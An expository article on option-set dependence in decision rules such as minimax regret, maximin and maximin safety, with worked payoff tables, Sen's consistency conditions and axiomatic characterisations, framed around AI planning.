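# Option-set dependence in decision rules for AI planning and choice

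## Menus, decision rules and the assumption that the menu is fixed

Decision theory studies how to choose among courses of action when the chooser has only partial knowledge of the world. Most of its rules start from a list of options and compute which one to pick. A rule shows option-set dependence when adding or removing an option that the chooser does not take changes which of the other options the rule picks. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (second edition, 1972; first published 1954), Savage imagined a butcher's customer who would buy a chicken but, on hearing that the shop also has geese, buys a duck instead. The customer does not buy a goose, and the news changes nothing about the ducks or the chickens. Savage thought it absurd to call such a choice the best one, but he granted that minimax regret, a rule he had introduced to statistics, can produce it.

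A customer in a shop chooses from a menu that is already set, but a planning program often works from a list that its designers, its users or the program itself drew up. Whoever draws up the list may then be able to steer the choice without making any option better or worse.

### States, options and menus

In Savage's omelet example, five good eggs are already broken into a bowl, and a sixth, still whole, may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A *state* is a way the world might be that the cook does not control. Here there are two states, one where the egg is good and one where it is rotten. An *outcome* (Savage's "consequence") is what happens to the cook, such as a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash. An *option* (his "act") is something the cook can choose, formally a function f that gives an outcome f(s) for every state s.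 Breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and five ruined eggs if it is rotten.

Savage counted two acts with the same outcome in every state as one act, so adding a duplicate does not lengthen the list. An option can also be a whole plan, such as "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", which turns a sequence of decisions into a single choice of policy.

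A *menu* M is the set of options the chooser can choose from. A *choice function* C specifies what the chooser would choose from each menu. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defines C as a function that assigns to every menu M a non-empty subset C(M) of M. If C(M) has more than one member, those options tie.

### Three rules

The payoff of option f in state s is u(f, s), a number that measures how good the outcome is. Three rules for choosing from a menu M recur in the literature.

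- Expected utility: pick the f in M with the largest Σₛ p(s) · u(f, s), where p(s) is the probability of state s.
- Maximin: pick the f in M with the largest minₛ u(f, s), that is, the best worst case.
- Minimax regret: pick the f in M with the smallest maxₛ [ max over g in M of u(g, s) − u(f, s) ].

The term in square brackets in the last line is the regret of f in state s, the gap between f's payoff and the best payoff available from the menu in that state.

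Savage's example of a suspect ladder shows the rules at work on a fixed menu. A person can replace the ladder or climb it, with these payoffs:

| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | 1 |

Under expected utility, the person climbs if the probability of a defect is below 2/11. Under maximin, the person buys, because the worst payoff from buying is −1 and the worst from climbing is −10. Buying has regrets of 0 and 2, and climbing has regrets of 9 and 0, so minimax regret also favours buying.

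Maximin and minimax regret disagree once a test becomes available. Suppose the test is free and errs one time in ten in either state, and add the option "climb only if the ladder passes". Its expected payoffs are −1.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.8 if it is sound. Because −1.9 is slightly worse than the −1 from throwing the ladder away, a person following maximin still throws it away. The new option's regrets are 0.9 and 0.2, so a person following minimax regret runs the test and acts on the result. Savage regarded maximin's disregard of evidence as fatal to its use in statistics. He made the same complaint in 1951, in a passage quoted in lecture slides from cemmap, the Centre for Microdata Methods and Practice, where he called the plain minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic" and denied that the label fits the regret version.

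Expected utility and maximin score each option using only its own row of the table, so adding an option leaves the existing scores unchanged. Minimax regret scores an option by its largest regret across states, where regret is the gap between the option's payoff and M, the best payoff any option gives in that state. If a new option beats all the others in some state, it raises their regret in that state by the same amount, which can change which of them has the smallest maximum regret.

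However, a rule that scores each row separately can still be unsound. Savage noted that maximin orders options consistently but violates his sure-thing principle, under which states where two options have the same payoff should not affect the choice between them. Suppose f yields 1 and 9 in two states, g yields 2 in each, and both options yield c in a third state. Maximin ranks them equally when c = 0 but favours g when c = 10.

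### Consistency across menus

We can state exactly what goes wrong at the butcher's by comparing C(M) for different menus. Economists and philosophers mostly use three conditions for this, which Amartya Sen named with Greek letters.

- Contraction consistency (Chernoff's condition, Sen's alpha): if x is in S, S is a subset of T, and x is in C(T), then x is in C(S).
- Beta: if x and y are both in C(S), and S is a subset of T, then x is in C(T) exactly when y is.
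- Gamma: if x is in C(S) and in C(T), then x is in C(S ∪ T).

Alpha requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a problem set from the University of Washington, describes a diner who chooses chocolate cake over lemon cake and ice cream. When the waiter says the ice cream has run out, the diner switches to lemon cake, which violates alpha. Students then have to find payoffs for which minimax regret violates it too.

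Beta and gamma restrict how choices can change when a menu grows. Gamma requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen when the menus are combined. A committee violates gamma if it would accept a candidate against either of two rivals alone but rejects the candidate when both rivals apply. Beta requires that if two options are both chosen from a menu, then after more options are added, either both are still chosen or neither is.

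If C covers every finite menu, alpha and gamma together hold exactly when some pairwise relation, "at least as good as", accounts for all the choices. Alpha and beta together are stronger and hold exactly when that relation is also a complete and transitive ranking. The weak axiom of revealed preference is equivalent to alpha and beta together. It requires that if x is in C(S) and y is also on the menu S, then y is in C(T) for a menu T containing x only if x is in C(T) too. According to Gray's *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, an exhaustive search of the choices recovers an underlying preference if and only if those choices obey alpha and beta.

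When there are no ties, option-set dependence is the same as a failure of alpha. The chooser takes y from the larger menu but something else from a smaller menu that still contains y. When ties are possible, there is a milder form that satisfies alpha. Suppose x and y tie when they are the only options, but only x is chosen once z is added. Everything chosen from the larger menu is still chosen from the smaller one, so alpha holds. But beta fails, because adding an option that is not chosen has broken the tie between x and y.

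### Three conditions with one name

The phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) refers to at least three different conditions, and arguments go wrong when a writer proves one but relies on another.

The *choice-function version* concerns menus of different sizes. For a chooser who always takes exactly one option, it requires that the option chosen from a menu T also be chosen from any smaller menu S drawn from T that still contains it. Without ties, this is the same condition as alpha.

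The *payoff version* requires the comparison of x with y to stay the same when the payoffs of a third option, z, change but the menu does not. Minimax regret fails both this and the choice-function version by the same mechanism, but a rule can satisfy one and fail the other. A contrived rule that applies maximin to two-option menus and expected utility to larger ones satisfies only the payoff version. Changing z's payoffs never affects the comparison of x with y, but deleting z may reverse it. If regret is instead measured against a reference set that doesn't depend on the menu, removing z from the menu doesn't affect the comparison, because z still counts in the reference set, but changing z's payoffs can reverse it, even when z is unavailable. This second case matters in practice because fixing the reference set is a natural repair for minimax regret, and it secures only the choice-function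 version.

*Luce's version*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959, is about choice probabilities. If P(x | S) is the probability of choosing x from S, then P(x | S) / P(y | S) must be the same for every menu S that contains both x and y. Suppose a chooser takes x 60 per cent of the time and y 40 per cent. If adding z changes the probabilities to 30 per cent for x, 20 per cent for y and 50 per cent for z, the condition still holds, because the odds of x against y remain 3 to 2. Any rule that gives each option a fixed positive weight and chooses in proportion to the weights has this property, including the softmax rule.

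Luce's condition is the one to test when the chooser is partly random, because then no option is strictly "unchosen" and a single switch could be due to chance. However, the condition is sensitive to duplicates. If x and y are equally likely and a second copy of y is listed as a separate entry of equal weight, the chance of x falls from a half to a third, even though Savage's definition counts both copies of y as one option.

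### Where the menu enters

All these rules take the menu as given, but they use it at different points. The main theory of Savage's 1954 book defines preference between pairs of acts before introducing larger menus. Loosely, a person prefers f to g if he would choose f when only those two acts were available. The first postulate is that these comparisons form a simple ordering, meaning that of any two acts at least one is not preferred to the other, and that the comparisons are transitive. From a finite set of available acts, the person then chooses one to which he prefers no other in the set. Adding or removing acts changes which acts he can choose but not how he ranks them.

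Savage's theory holds fixed a collection of acts much larger than the menu. The ranking covers every function from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could carry it out. The encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* describes this idealisation as a rich repertoire of actions, with a constant act for each outcome that produces it in every state. Savage's omelet example has six outcomes and two states, which makes 6² = 36 functions, and the cook can perform three of them. The other 33 include one that yields a six-egg omelet with no saucer to wash even when the sixth egg is rotten, and another that yields it only when the egg is rotten.

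The standard complaint against Savage's theory is that it requires people to rank acts that nobody could perform. Savage wanted choices, not introspective reports, to settle what a person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* observes that if preference merely represents choice or the disposition to choose, a complete ranking follows almost automatically, on the assumption that the person must choose something. But when an act is impossible, it is hard to see what the relevant choice would be. Later work has reduced the demand. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, showed that two constant acts of unequal value are enough if the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* also points to a result by Richard Bradley that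 does without the full set of functions from states to outcomes by adding structure elsewhere. These changes reduce the theory's reliance on imaginary acts, but they don't make the ranking depend on the menu.

The regret rule, which goes back to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), can't be applied without a menu. In the notation of his 1954 book, the "loss" of an act f in a given state is the highest income that any act in the available set F would give in that state, minus the income of f. Computing this loss therefore requires deciding what F contains. It could be the *feasible set*, everything the person could carry out, or the *candidate set*, the options that a planner has generated and compares. The *reference set*, against which one computes regret, could differ from both.

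Savage also included lotteries over the basic acts in F, and this alone changes the answer in the ladder example without the test. Climbing with probability 2/11 and buying otherwise has a maximum regret of 18/11, about 1.64, compared with 2 for buying outright.

Neither theory includes a method for drawing up the list. Savage wrote that it is "utterly ridiculous" to weigh every possible policy for one's whole life, and that even a picnic is too much to plan that way, so people confine their attention to small worlds. He could give no criteria for selecting these worlds and said the selection depends on judgment and experience. The effect of a bad judgment depends on the decision rule. If the ranking ignores the menu, leaving out a poor option does no harm, and leaving out a good one only removes the chance to take it. Under minimax regret, the omission can also change the order of the remaining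 options.

Savage defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb that is sometimes practical when "best" is too hard to define, and said he knew of nobody who had maintained that it finds the best act. A consistent notion of best would require a simple ordering of acts, and an ordering that respects the sure-thing principle in practice introduces probabilities, which the users of minimax rules were trying to avoid.

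### Two look-alikes

A choice that reverses when a third option is added does not always count against a decision rule, because the menu itself can carry information. In an example of Sen's, a person can take an apple from a basket or leave it, and politely leaves it after inferring that it is the last one. If "take another apple" is added to the menu, there are evidently at least two apples, and the person takes the first. This formally violates alpha. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

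Here the menu has served as evidence about the state. An expected-utility maximiser who learns something from the menu M should replace p(s) with p(s | M), and the ranking may then change in a way that is consistent with expected-utility theory. One can check for this by telling the person beforehand how many apples there are. If the reversal disappears, the menu affected the choice only through the information it provided.

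People may often read menus this way. In *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) propose that someone who receives a set of options from another person may assume it was selected on purpose and draw conclusions about that person's goals. They report two experiments in which social cues shifted choices, and suggest that such inferences could contribute to the decoy effect. In the classic version, people choose between a cheaper beer and a better one. Adding a third beer, about as good as the better one but much more expensive, draws buyers towards the better one. The third beer is a *decoy*, an option added to change the choice among the others. The shift violates Luce's version of IIA, but it does not by itself show whether buyers made inferences from the menu or only compared the beers.

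Redescribing the options can also accommodate such cases. Sen's dinner guest, who never takes the largest slice of cake, has no consistent ranking of slices but may have a consistent ranking of slices paired with how polite it is to take them. Dietrich and List build this into a theory in which people rank bundles of properties, some of which, like "the largest on offer", relate an option to its menu. But if redescription goes so far that every description includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus, and alpha, beta and gamma hold trivially because there are no shared options to compare.

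Option-set dependence can also be confused with cases where an added option changes the outcomes of the old ones. Suppose a city turns a car lane into a bus lane. A commuter who never rides the bus may switch from car to train because driving has become slower. The payoffs in the old rows of the table have changed, so any sensible rule may choose differently. Option-set dependence in the strict sense requires that the old rows and the chooser's information stay exactly the same.

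The word "regret" can be confusing because the formula counts the shortfall even if nobody ever learns of it. If a person will feel worse for having passed up something better, that feeling is part of the outcome and belongs in u, where expected utility can handle it like any other consequence. Savage preferred "loss" partly because "regret" suggests that the person must eventually find out about the shortfall.

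## Minimax regret when one option is added

A planner has to choose between two options, A and B, without knowing which of two states holds. A third option, C, may or may not be on the menu. The payoffs are:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | −5 | 12 |

If the menu contains only A and B, the best payoffs are 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 to 12 and leaves the best payoff in state 1 at 10. The regrets change as follows:

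| | Regrets without C | Largest | Regrets with C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 12 | 12 |
| B | 6, 0 | 6 | 6, 7 | 7 |
| C | – | – | 15, 0 | 15 |

Minimax regret picks A when the options are A and B, but it picks B when C is added. C ranks last of the three, and adding it doesn't change the payoffs of A or B.

Adding C reverses the ranking of A and B because it changes where B's largest regret occurs. Without C, the rule compares A's shortfall of 5 in state 2 with B's shortfall of 6 in state 1, so it ranks A higher. With C, both options have their largest regret in state 2, where B does better, so the rule ranks B higher. A's 6-point advantage in state 1 no longer affects the comparison, although the planner has learned nothing about which state is more likely.

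At equal odds, the expected payoffs are 5 for A, 4.5 for B and 3.5 for C, so expected utility picks A whether or not C is available. The worst payoffs are 0, 4 and −5, so maximin picks B in both cases.

In the terms of the previous section, the planner violates contraction consistency, because it chooses B from the menu of three but not once C is removed. It also violates gamma, because it chooses A from the menu of A and B and from the menu of A and C (where the largest regrets are 12 and 15), but not from the menu of all three.

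Adding C moved the planner towards the steadier option, but adding an option can also have the opposite effect. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) describes a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will tolerate, or ten are, which is too many. Continuing is worth 10,000 in the good state and −10,000 in the bad one, going back is worth 0 in both, and stopping to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999. The robot checks, because the largest regret is 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for each of the other two options. If the robot can also take a gamble worth 20,000 in the good state and −20,000 in the bad one, the largest regret becomes 14,999 for checking, 10,000 for continuing, and 20,000 for both going back and the gamble. The robot then continues the delivery without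 checking, even though it doesn't take the gamble.

Letting the planner randomise does not remove the effect. Without C, the lottery over A and B with the smallest maximum regret makes A the likelier choice, with a probability of 6/11. When C is added, the best lottery gives A a probability of zero, B 15/16 and C 1/16, so C is no longer strictly an unchosen option.

### Which additions matter

A new option that is not strictly best in any state leaves the best payoffs unchanged, so the regrets of the old options stay the same. Halpern and Leung include this among their axioms as the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. The planner may still choose the new option. For example, an option that pays 8 and 4, added to the menu of A and B, has regrets of 2 and 1, so the planner chooses it. The largest regrets of A and B are still 5 and 6, so their order does not change.

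Being strictly best somewhere is necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. Let C pay −5 in state 1 and t in state 2.

- If t is below 6, the planner still picks A, even though C is the best option in state 2 once t passes 5.
- If t is between 6 and 20, the planner picks B.
- If t is above 20, the planner picks C itself.

So there is a wide range in which adding C changes the planner's choice from A to B, even though C is not chosen. How bad C is in state 1 does not affect the regrets of A and B. If its payoff in that state were −500 instead of −5, C would be even less attractive but would still change the choice from A to B. A decoy for this rule therefore need not be an option that anyone would want.

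Removing an option can also reorder the rest. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, consider a player, Ida, with four actions. Action u gives her 5 if her opponent, Joe, plays left and 0 if he plays right. The corresponding payoffs are 3 and 0 for m, 1 and 3 for c, and 1 and 2 for d. Ida believes only that the probability of right is between 0.25 and 1, and she minimises her largest expected regret over that range. With all four actions available, u, m and c tie, each with a largest expected regret of 3. Removing u lowers the best payoff against left from 5 to 3, which cuts the largest expected regret of c to 1.5. The largest expected regret of m stays at 3, because it occurs when Joe is certain to play right, and the best payoff against right is still 3. Ida now strictly prefers c to m. Galeazzi and Marti conclude that a single preference order cannot represent her,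 so they model players with choice functions instead.

### Cycles between pairs

On any one menu, minimax regret gives each option a number, so the resulting ranking is complete and transitive. The trouble starts when a planner combines comparisons from different menus. Take three options and three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

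If only x and y are available, the largest regret is 1 for x and 2 for y, so minimax regret chooses x. Similarly, y beats z by the same margin when x is absent, and z beats x when y is absent. When all three are available, they tie because each has a largest regret of 2. Expected utility with equal probabilities and maximin both rank the options equally in every comparison. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example with the same kind of cycle.

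Because of the cycle, if a planner works through a list two at a time and keeps the winner, the order of the list determines the result, and the option left until last wins. If the planner starts with x and y, x beats y and then loses to z. If it starts with y and z, it ends up with x, and if it starts with z and x, it ends up with y.

Anderson and Zachary give another example, designed to show that a minimax choice may not be the best one under any probabilities. Across three states, x has costs of 4, 3 and 3, y has costs of 0, 5 and 2, and z has costs of 5, 0 and 0. The lowest cost in each state is 0, so regrets equal costs, and minimax regret picks x, whose largest regret is 4 against 5 for each of the others. If only x and y are available, it picks y, with a largest regret of 2 against 4. If only x and z are available, it picks z, with 1 against 3. So the rule rejects x when it is paired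 with either y or z, but picks it when all three are available. No probabilities make x the best choice, because tossing a fair coin between y and z gives expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than those of x in every state. A planner who can toss coins would therefore never pick x, and this example counts against the rule only where randomising is not possible.

### Measuring from the worst option

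*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) proposes a rule that measures how far an option is above the worst one, whereas regret measures how far it is below the best. The safety of option f in state s is u(f, s) minus the lowest payoff that any option on the menu gives in s. The rule picks the option with the largest minimum safety across states. The economist Takashi Hayashi had already used an equivalent rule in a proof, calling it "maximin joy".

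Under this rule, even an option that is worse than both A and B in every state can decide between them:

| Added option | Smallest safety of A | Smallest safety of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| (3, −4) | 4 | 1 | A |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 5 | B |

Neither addition affects minimax regret, since neither is ever the best option. Expected utility and maximin are also unaffected. Maximin safety is affected because the additions lower the worst payoffs. Adding (3, −4) lowers the worst payoff mainly in state 2, where A was worst, so A gains a margin there. Adding (−1, −1) lowers the worst payoff by 5 in state 1, where B was worst, and by only 1 in state 2.

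In both cases the addition breaks a tie, but Gulko and Leung also construct a strict reversal. Three options pay (9, 2, 6), (5, 3, 7) and (4, 8, 8) in three states. Their smallest safeties are 0, 1 and 0, so (5, 3, 7) wins. Adding (1, 5, 6), which is worse than (4, 8, 8) in every state, raises the smallest safety of (4, 8, 8) to 2, so (4, 8, 8) wins instead.

Gulko and Leung offer the rule partly as an explanation of the decoy effect in people. They cite an experiment in which 36 per cent of 106 people preferred a Cross pen to $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered another 115 people a second, unattractive pen as well, 46 per cent took the Cross pen and 2 per cent took the unattractive one. The rule accounts for this only if we also assume that the pens and the cash differ in value across several states. Without uncertainty there is only one state, and subtracting the same worst payoff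 from every option can't change their order. Nothing in the pen experiment provides such states, but Gulko and Leung's main example does have them. A buyer compares a travel camera with a sports camera without knowing whether a safari or a World Cup lies ahead, and adding an obsolete travel camera shifts the choice towards the newer travel camera.

They argue that the rule can also be reasonable, using an example of hunters who are running from a bear towards a bend and don't know whether the road beyond it is wet or dry. Sprinting covers 1 unit if it is wet and 9 if it is dry, hustling covers 3 or 6, and jogging covers 2 either way. Once jogging is possible, a hunter who hustles is never the slowest. But this protects him only if other hunters sprint and jog, because an option that nobody takes puts no one behind him. When he has companions, the slowest gets caught, so a payoff table should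 record who gets caught instead of the distance covered. The example is a good reason to care about rank in a contest, but a much weaker reason to measure against options that nobody takes.

### What each rule gives up

Since the early 1950s, theorists have tried to settle such disputes by listing conditions that a sensible rule should meet and working out which rules meet them. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* applied this method to criteria for decisions under uncertainty. It was a RAND memorandum in 1951 and was published as a chapter in 1954. Herman Chernoff's *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* also appeared in 1954, but his axioms were already in circulation. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Leonid Hurwicz took the axioms for his own characterisation from a discussion paper by Chernoff, before Milnor's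 paper appeared.

One disputed condition is menu independence, which Milnor called row adjunction. Under it, adding an option never changes the order of the old ones. The other is von Neumann–Morgenstern independence, which concerns risks that the planner can't influence. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the planner's choice takes effect. On heads, the planner gets the payoff of A or B as before. On tails, he gets 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, whichever option he chose. Since the tails payoffs are the same either way, it seems they should not affect the choice between A and B.

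Maximin fails this test. Averaged over the coin, A's payoffs are now 5 and 10, and B's are 2 and 12.5. The worst payoffs are 5 for A and 2 for B, so maximin picks A, whereas it picked B without the coin. Minimax regret passes, because the shared payoffs cancel when one option's payoff is subtracted from another's. The regrets are 0 and 2.5 for A, and 3 and 0 for B. These are half of what they were without the coin, so minimax regret still picks A.

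TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) gives a simpler condition of the same kind, called bonus invariance. If every option pays the same extra amount in one state, the choice should not change. Adding 10 to every payoff in state 2 gives A payoffs of 10 and 10 and B payoffs of 4 and 15. Maximin then switches from B to A, but the regrets stay the same.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show how these conditions pick out the rules. They start from six conditions that maximin, minimax regret and maximin safety all satisfy:

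- Within a menu, the ranking is complete and transitive.
- The labels of options and states do not matter.
- An option that is strictly better in every state ranks higher.
- A lottery between two equally ranked options is at least as good as either.
- Rankings carry over to the limit when payoffs change gradually.
- Listing a state twice changes nothing.

They then add one condition about the menu and one about shared risks. Full menu independence leaves only maximin when combined with von Neumann–Morgenstern independence limited to shared risks that have the same payoffs in every state. Full von Neumann–Morgenstern independence leaves only minimax regret if the planner may ignore added options that are never uniquely best, and only maximin safety if the planner may ignore added options that are never uniquely worst. Expected utility satisfies both menu independence and full von Neumann–Morgenstern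 independence, but it needs a probability for each state.

| Rule | Additions that cannot reorder the old options | Can a shared risk reorder them? | Needs probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Any | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | Those never strictly best in any state | No | No |
| Maximin safety | Those never strictly worst in any state | No | No |

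Giving every state equal weight lets a planner use expected utility without estimating probabilities and avoids sensitivity to the list of options, but it makes the choice depend on how finely the planner divides up the states. Suppose state 2 is split into two versions that differ in a detail irrelevant to the payoffs. The payoffs of A become 10, 0 and 0, and those of B become 4, 5 and 5. At equal weights, the average is 3.3 for A and 4.7 for B, so the planner switches from A to B. A planner with real probabilities would divide the probability of state 2 between its two versions and still pick A. The split does not affect minimax regret or maximin.

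Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms single out one rule only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap across states. If every payoff possible in a recession is below every payoff possible in a boom, a rule that applies maximin to the boom states alone also satisfies Milnor's axioms for maximin. The condition about labels does not exclude this rule, because swapping a boom state with a recession state would create payoffs that are impossible in those states.

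The economist Jörg Stoye's axioms for minimax regret, which Anderson and Zachary summarise, retain two weaker forms of menu independence. The first covers options whose payoffs are the same in every state. For example, a sure payoff of 4 has less regret than a sure payoff of 3 whatever else is on the menu. The second is the condition about added options that are never strictly best.

### Why a regret rule cannot keep IIA

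Anderson and Zachary's Lemma 2 rules out nearly every attempt to repair minimax regret by combining the regrets in some way other than taking the largest. The lemma applies to menus of at least three options and to any rule that minimises f(R₁, …, Rₛ), where R₁ to Rₛ are an option's regrets in the s states, and f is continuous and never decreases when a regret rises. If such a rule also satisfies the payoff version of IIA, meaning that changing the costs of a third option never changes how two others compare, then it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Setting aside the trivial f that makes every option tie, the argument has four steps.

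1. *Equal shifts preserve the order.* Take two options with regrets R and R′. Lowering the cost of a third option in state 1 can raise the regret of both options in that state by the same amount a. By IIA, this can't change which of them ranks higher. Repeating the move in other states, and raising the third option's costs to go in the opposite direction, shows that the order of R and R′ survives any common shift that leaves all the regrets non-negative.

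2. *Ties extend along straight lines.* Suppose f gives R and R + d the same value, and consider the halfway point R + d/2. If f were higher at R than at the halfway point, then shifting both points by d/2 would make f higher at the halfway point than at R + d. So f would be higher at R than at R + d, which contradicts the tie. The same reasoning excludes a lower value at R, so the halfway point also ties. It works for any fraction of d, and continuity fills in the rest of the line.

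3. *Ties form parallel flat surfaces.* Since ties extend along lines, the points that tie with a given R form a flat surface. By step 1, the surface through any other point is parallel to it. All these surfaces are perpendicular to a single list of weights p₁, …, pₛ, so f depends only on the weighted sum Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ. Because f never decreases when a regret rises, no weight is negative, and rescaling makes them add up to 1. They can then serve as probabilities.

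4. *Expected regret ranks options as expected cost does.* Write cᵢ(x) for the cost of option x in state i. Its regret there is cᵢ(x) minus the lowest cost on the menu in state i, so

 Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ(x) = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ(x) − Σᵢ pᵢ min over z of cᵢ(z).

 The last term is the same for every x on the menu and therefore can't affect the choice.

The opening table shows that minimax regret fails at step 1. Without C, the regrets are (0, 5) for A and (6, 0) for B, so A has the smaller maximum. Adding C raises both regrets in state 2 by 7, giving (0, 12) and (6, 7), so B has the smaller maximum. Averaging the regrets with fixed weights would not change the ranking. At equal odds, the expected regrets of A and B are 2.5 and 3 without C, and 6 and 6.5 with it. The gap is 0.5 both times, which is also the gap between their expected payoffs.

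Minimax regret depends on the option set because it takes a maximum across states after subtracting a benchmark that the menu determines. Using regret does not by itself create this dependence. If a planner instead averages regrets over one probability distribution, adding an option does not change the ranking of the existing ones.

The proof also covers a variant in which the planner measures each option against the average cost on the menu instead of the lowest. Anderson and Zachary could not extend it to the median. In the opening table, both variants still pick A without C and B with it. Using the average also creates a new problem, because adding an option that is never the best can now change the choice, which cannot happen under ordinary minimax regret. For example, adding (−1, −1) to the menu of A and B lowers the average payoffs to 4.3 and 1.3. The largest shortfall from the average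 is then 1.3 for A and 0.3 for B, so the planner switches from A to B.

Lemma 2 does not rule out using a fixed reference set, the repair mentioned earlier, because step 1 works only if regrets shift when the costs of another option on the menu change.

### Between one probability distribution and none

A planner may have some idea of the probabilities without being able to settle on one distribution. Minimax expected regret, which Halpern and Leung build on, picks the option with the smallest maximum expected regret across all the distributions the planner considers possible. It ranks options as expected utility does when there is only one such distribution, and is the same as minimax regret when every distribution is possible. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, derives a rule of this kind from axioms about a person who anticipates regret but judges some states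 more likely than others.

Applying this rule to the opening table shows how much uncertainty the reversal needs. Suppose the planner thinks the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Without C, the largest expected regret is 3 for A and 3.6 for B, so the planner picks A. With C, it is 7.2 for A, 6.6 for B and 9 for C, so the planner picks B. If the range is instead 0.48 to 0.52, the planner picks A from both menus. The largest expected regrets for A and B are then 2.6 and 3.12 without C, and 6.24 and 6.52 with C. A has a higher expected payoff than B when the probability of state 1 is above 5/11, or about 0.45. If the whole range lies above that figure, adding C can't make the planner prefer B to A.

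*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) turns this connection into a definition, using failures of IIA to identify when a chooser perceives ambiguity. In the opening table, for example, strictly preferring A to B on the short menu requires a probability above 5/11 for state 1, and strictly preferring B to A on the long menu requires one below 5/11, so no single probability can explain both choices. An observer who sees the switch and knows that the payoffs and information did not change can infer that the planner is not maximising expected utility with one fixed distribution.

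Evidence can reduce the rule's dependence on the option set. Halpern and Leung attach a weight to each distribution, multiply expected regrets by these weights, and reduce the weight of distributions that predicted the evidence poorly. In the cupcake example, a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is less likely if ten are broken, so the weight of that hypothesis falls from 1 to about 0.39. Continuing now has a maximum weighted regret of about 3,900, compared with 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues even when the gamble is unavailable. If the gamble is added, the robot takes it, but continuing still ranks above checking, so the gamble no longer reverses their order. If the process generating the evidence is stable, the weights concentrate on one distribution as evidence accumulates, and the rule approaches expected utility maximization.

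### Is it irrational to switch?

Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because it sometimes violates IIA. In the opening table, choosing A over B gains 6 in state 1 and loses 5 in state 2. These are the only differences between the two options, and adding C changes neither. A planner who picks A, learns about C, rejects it and then switches to B would have to explain what he gains by switching. He can't cite B's better payoff in state 2, because B was already 5 points better there when he chose A.

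A defender of minimax regret can reply that the planner aims to stay close to the best attainable payoff, not to compare A with B in isolation. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, recommends the rule because it can be read as staying uniformly close to the best choice across states. By that standard, adding C changes the merits of A. Before C was added, choosing A guaranteed a payoff within 5 of the best attainable. Now A guarantees only a payoff within 12 of the best, while B guarantees one within 7, so a planner with this aim would be mistaken to stay with A.

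Sen's point about external reference partly supports this reply. The switch from A to B doesn't prove that the planner is confused, because both choices serve its objective. But the argument only shows that the violation is not irrational in itself. The two sides disagree about whether to adopt closeness to the best as an objective, and the argument gives no reason to do so.

The case for that objective depends on what "attainable" means. With C on the menu, the benchmark is 10 in state 1 and 12 in state 2. No option yields both, and neither does any lottery over the three, so only someone who knew the state in advance could count on them. This benchmark makes sense for a regulator or manager whose superiors will compare the result with the best that anyone could have done, because falling 12 short may then have consequences of its own. For a planner who only wants high payoffs, it is harder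 to see why a payoff of 12 that he would not have pursued should make him give up 6 points in state 1.

Much of the practical support for minimax regret comes from comparisons with maximin, where its defenders have strong examples. Manski considers a planner who knows the success rate of an existing treatment and has trial data on a new one. As long as the new treatment might be worse, maximin always assigns the existing one, however well the trial went. Minimax regret comes close to assigning whichever treatment has the higher observed success rate. Anderson and Zachary describe a disaster scenario in which every option does badly. If a third state is added in which A yields −100 and B yields −101, maximin picks A because of that state alone, whereas the regrets in that state are 0 and 1 and don't affect the minimax regret choice.

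Anderson and Zachary also simulated random problems with three options and two equally likely states, with costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3286 for minimax regret and 0.3429 for the rule that minimises the worst cost. Picking the option with the lowest average cost would have given 0.325, so minimax regret lost little by ignoring the probabilities. But the options were generated at random, so these results don't show how well minimax regret does when someone with a stake in the decision chooses which options to include.

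These examples favour regret over maximin but don't answer Chernoff's objection, because expected utility handles them too. Defenders of regret reply that the probabilities expected utility needs may not exist. Anderson and Zachary give the example of the future share of British homes heated by hydrogen, which depends on government policy, technology and public attitudes. They see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to it. If they are right, a planner in this position must either accept that unchosen options or shared risks will sometimes influence the choice, or drop another of the axioms, such as the requirement to rank every pair of options.

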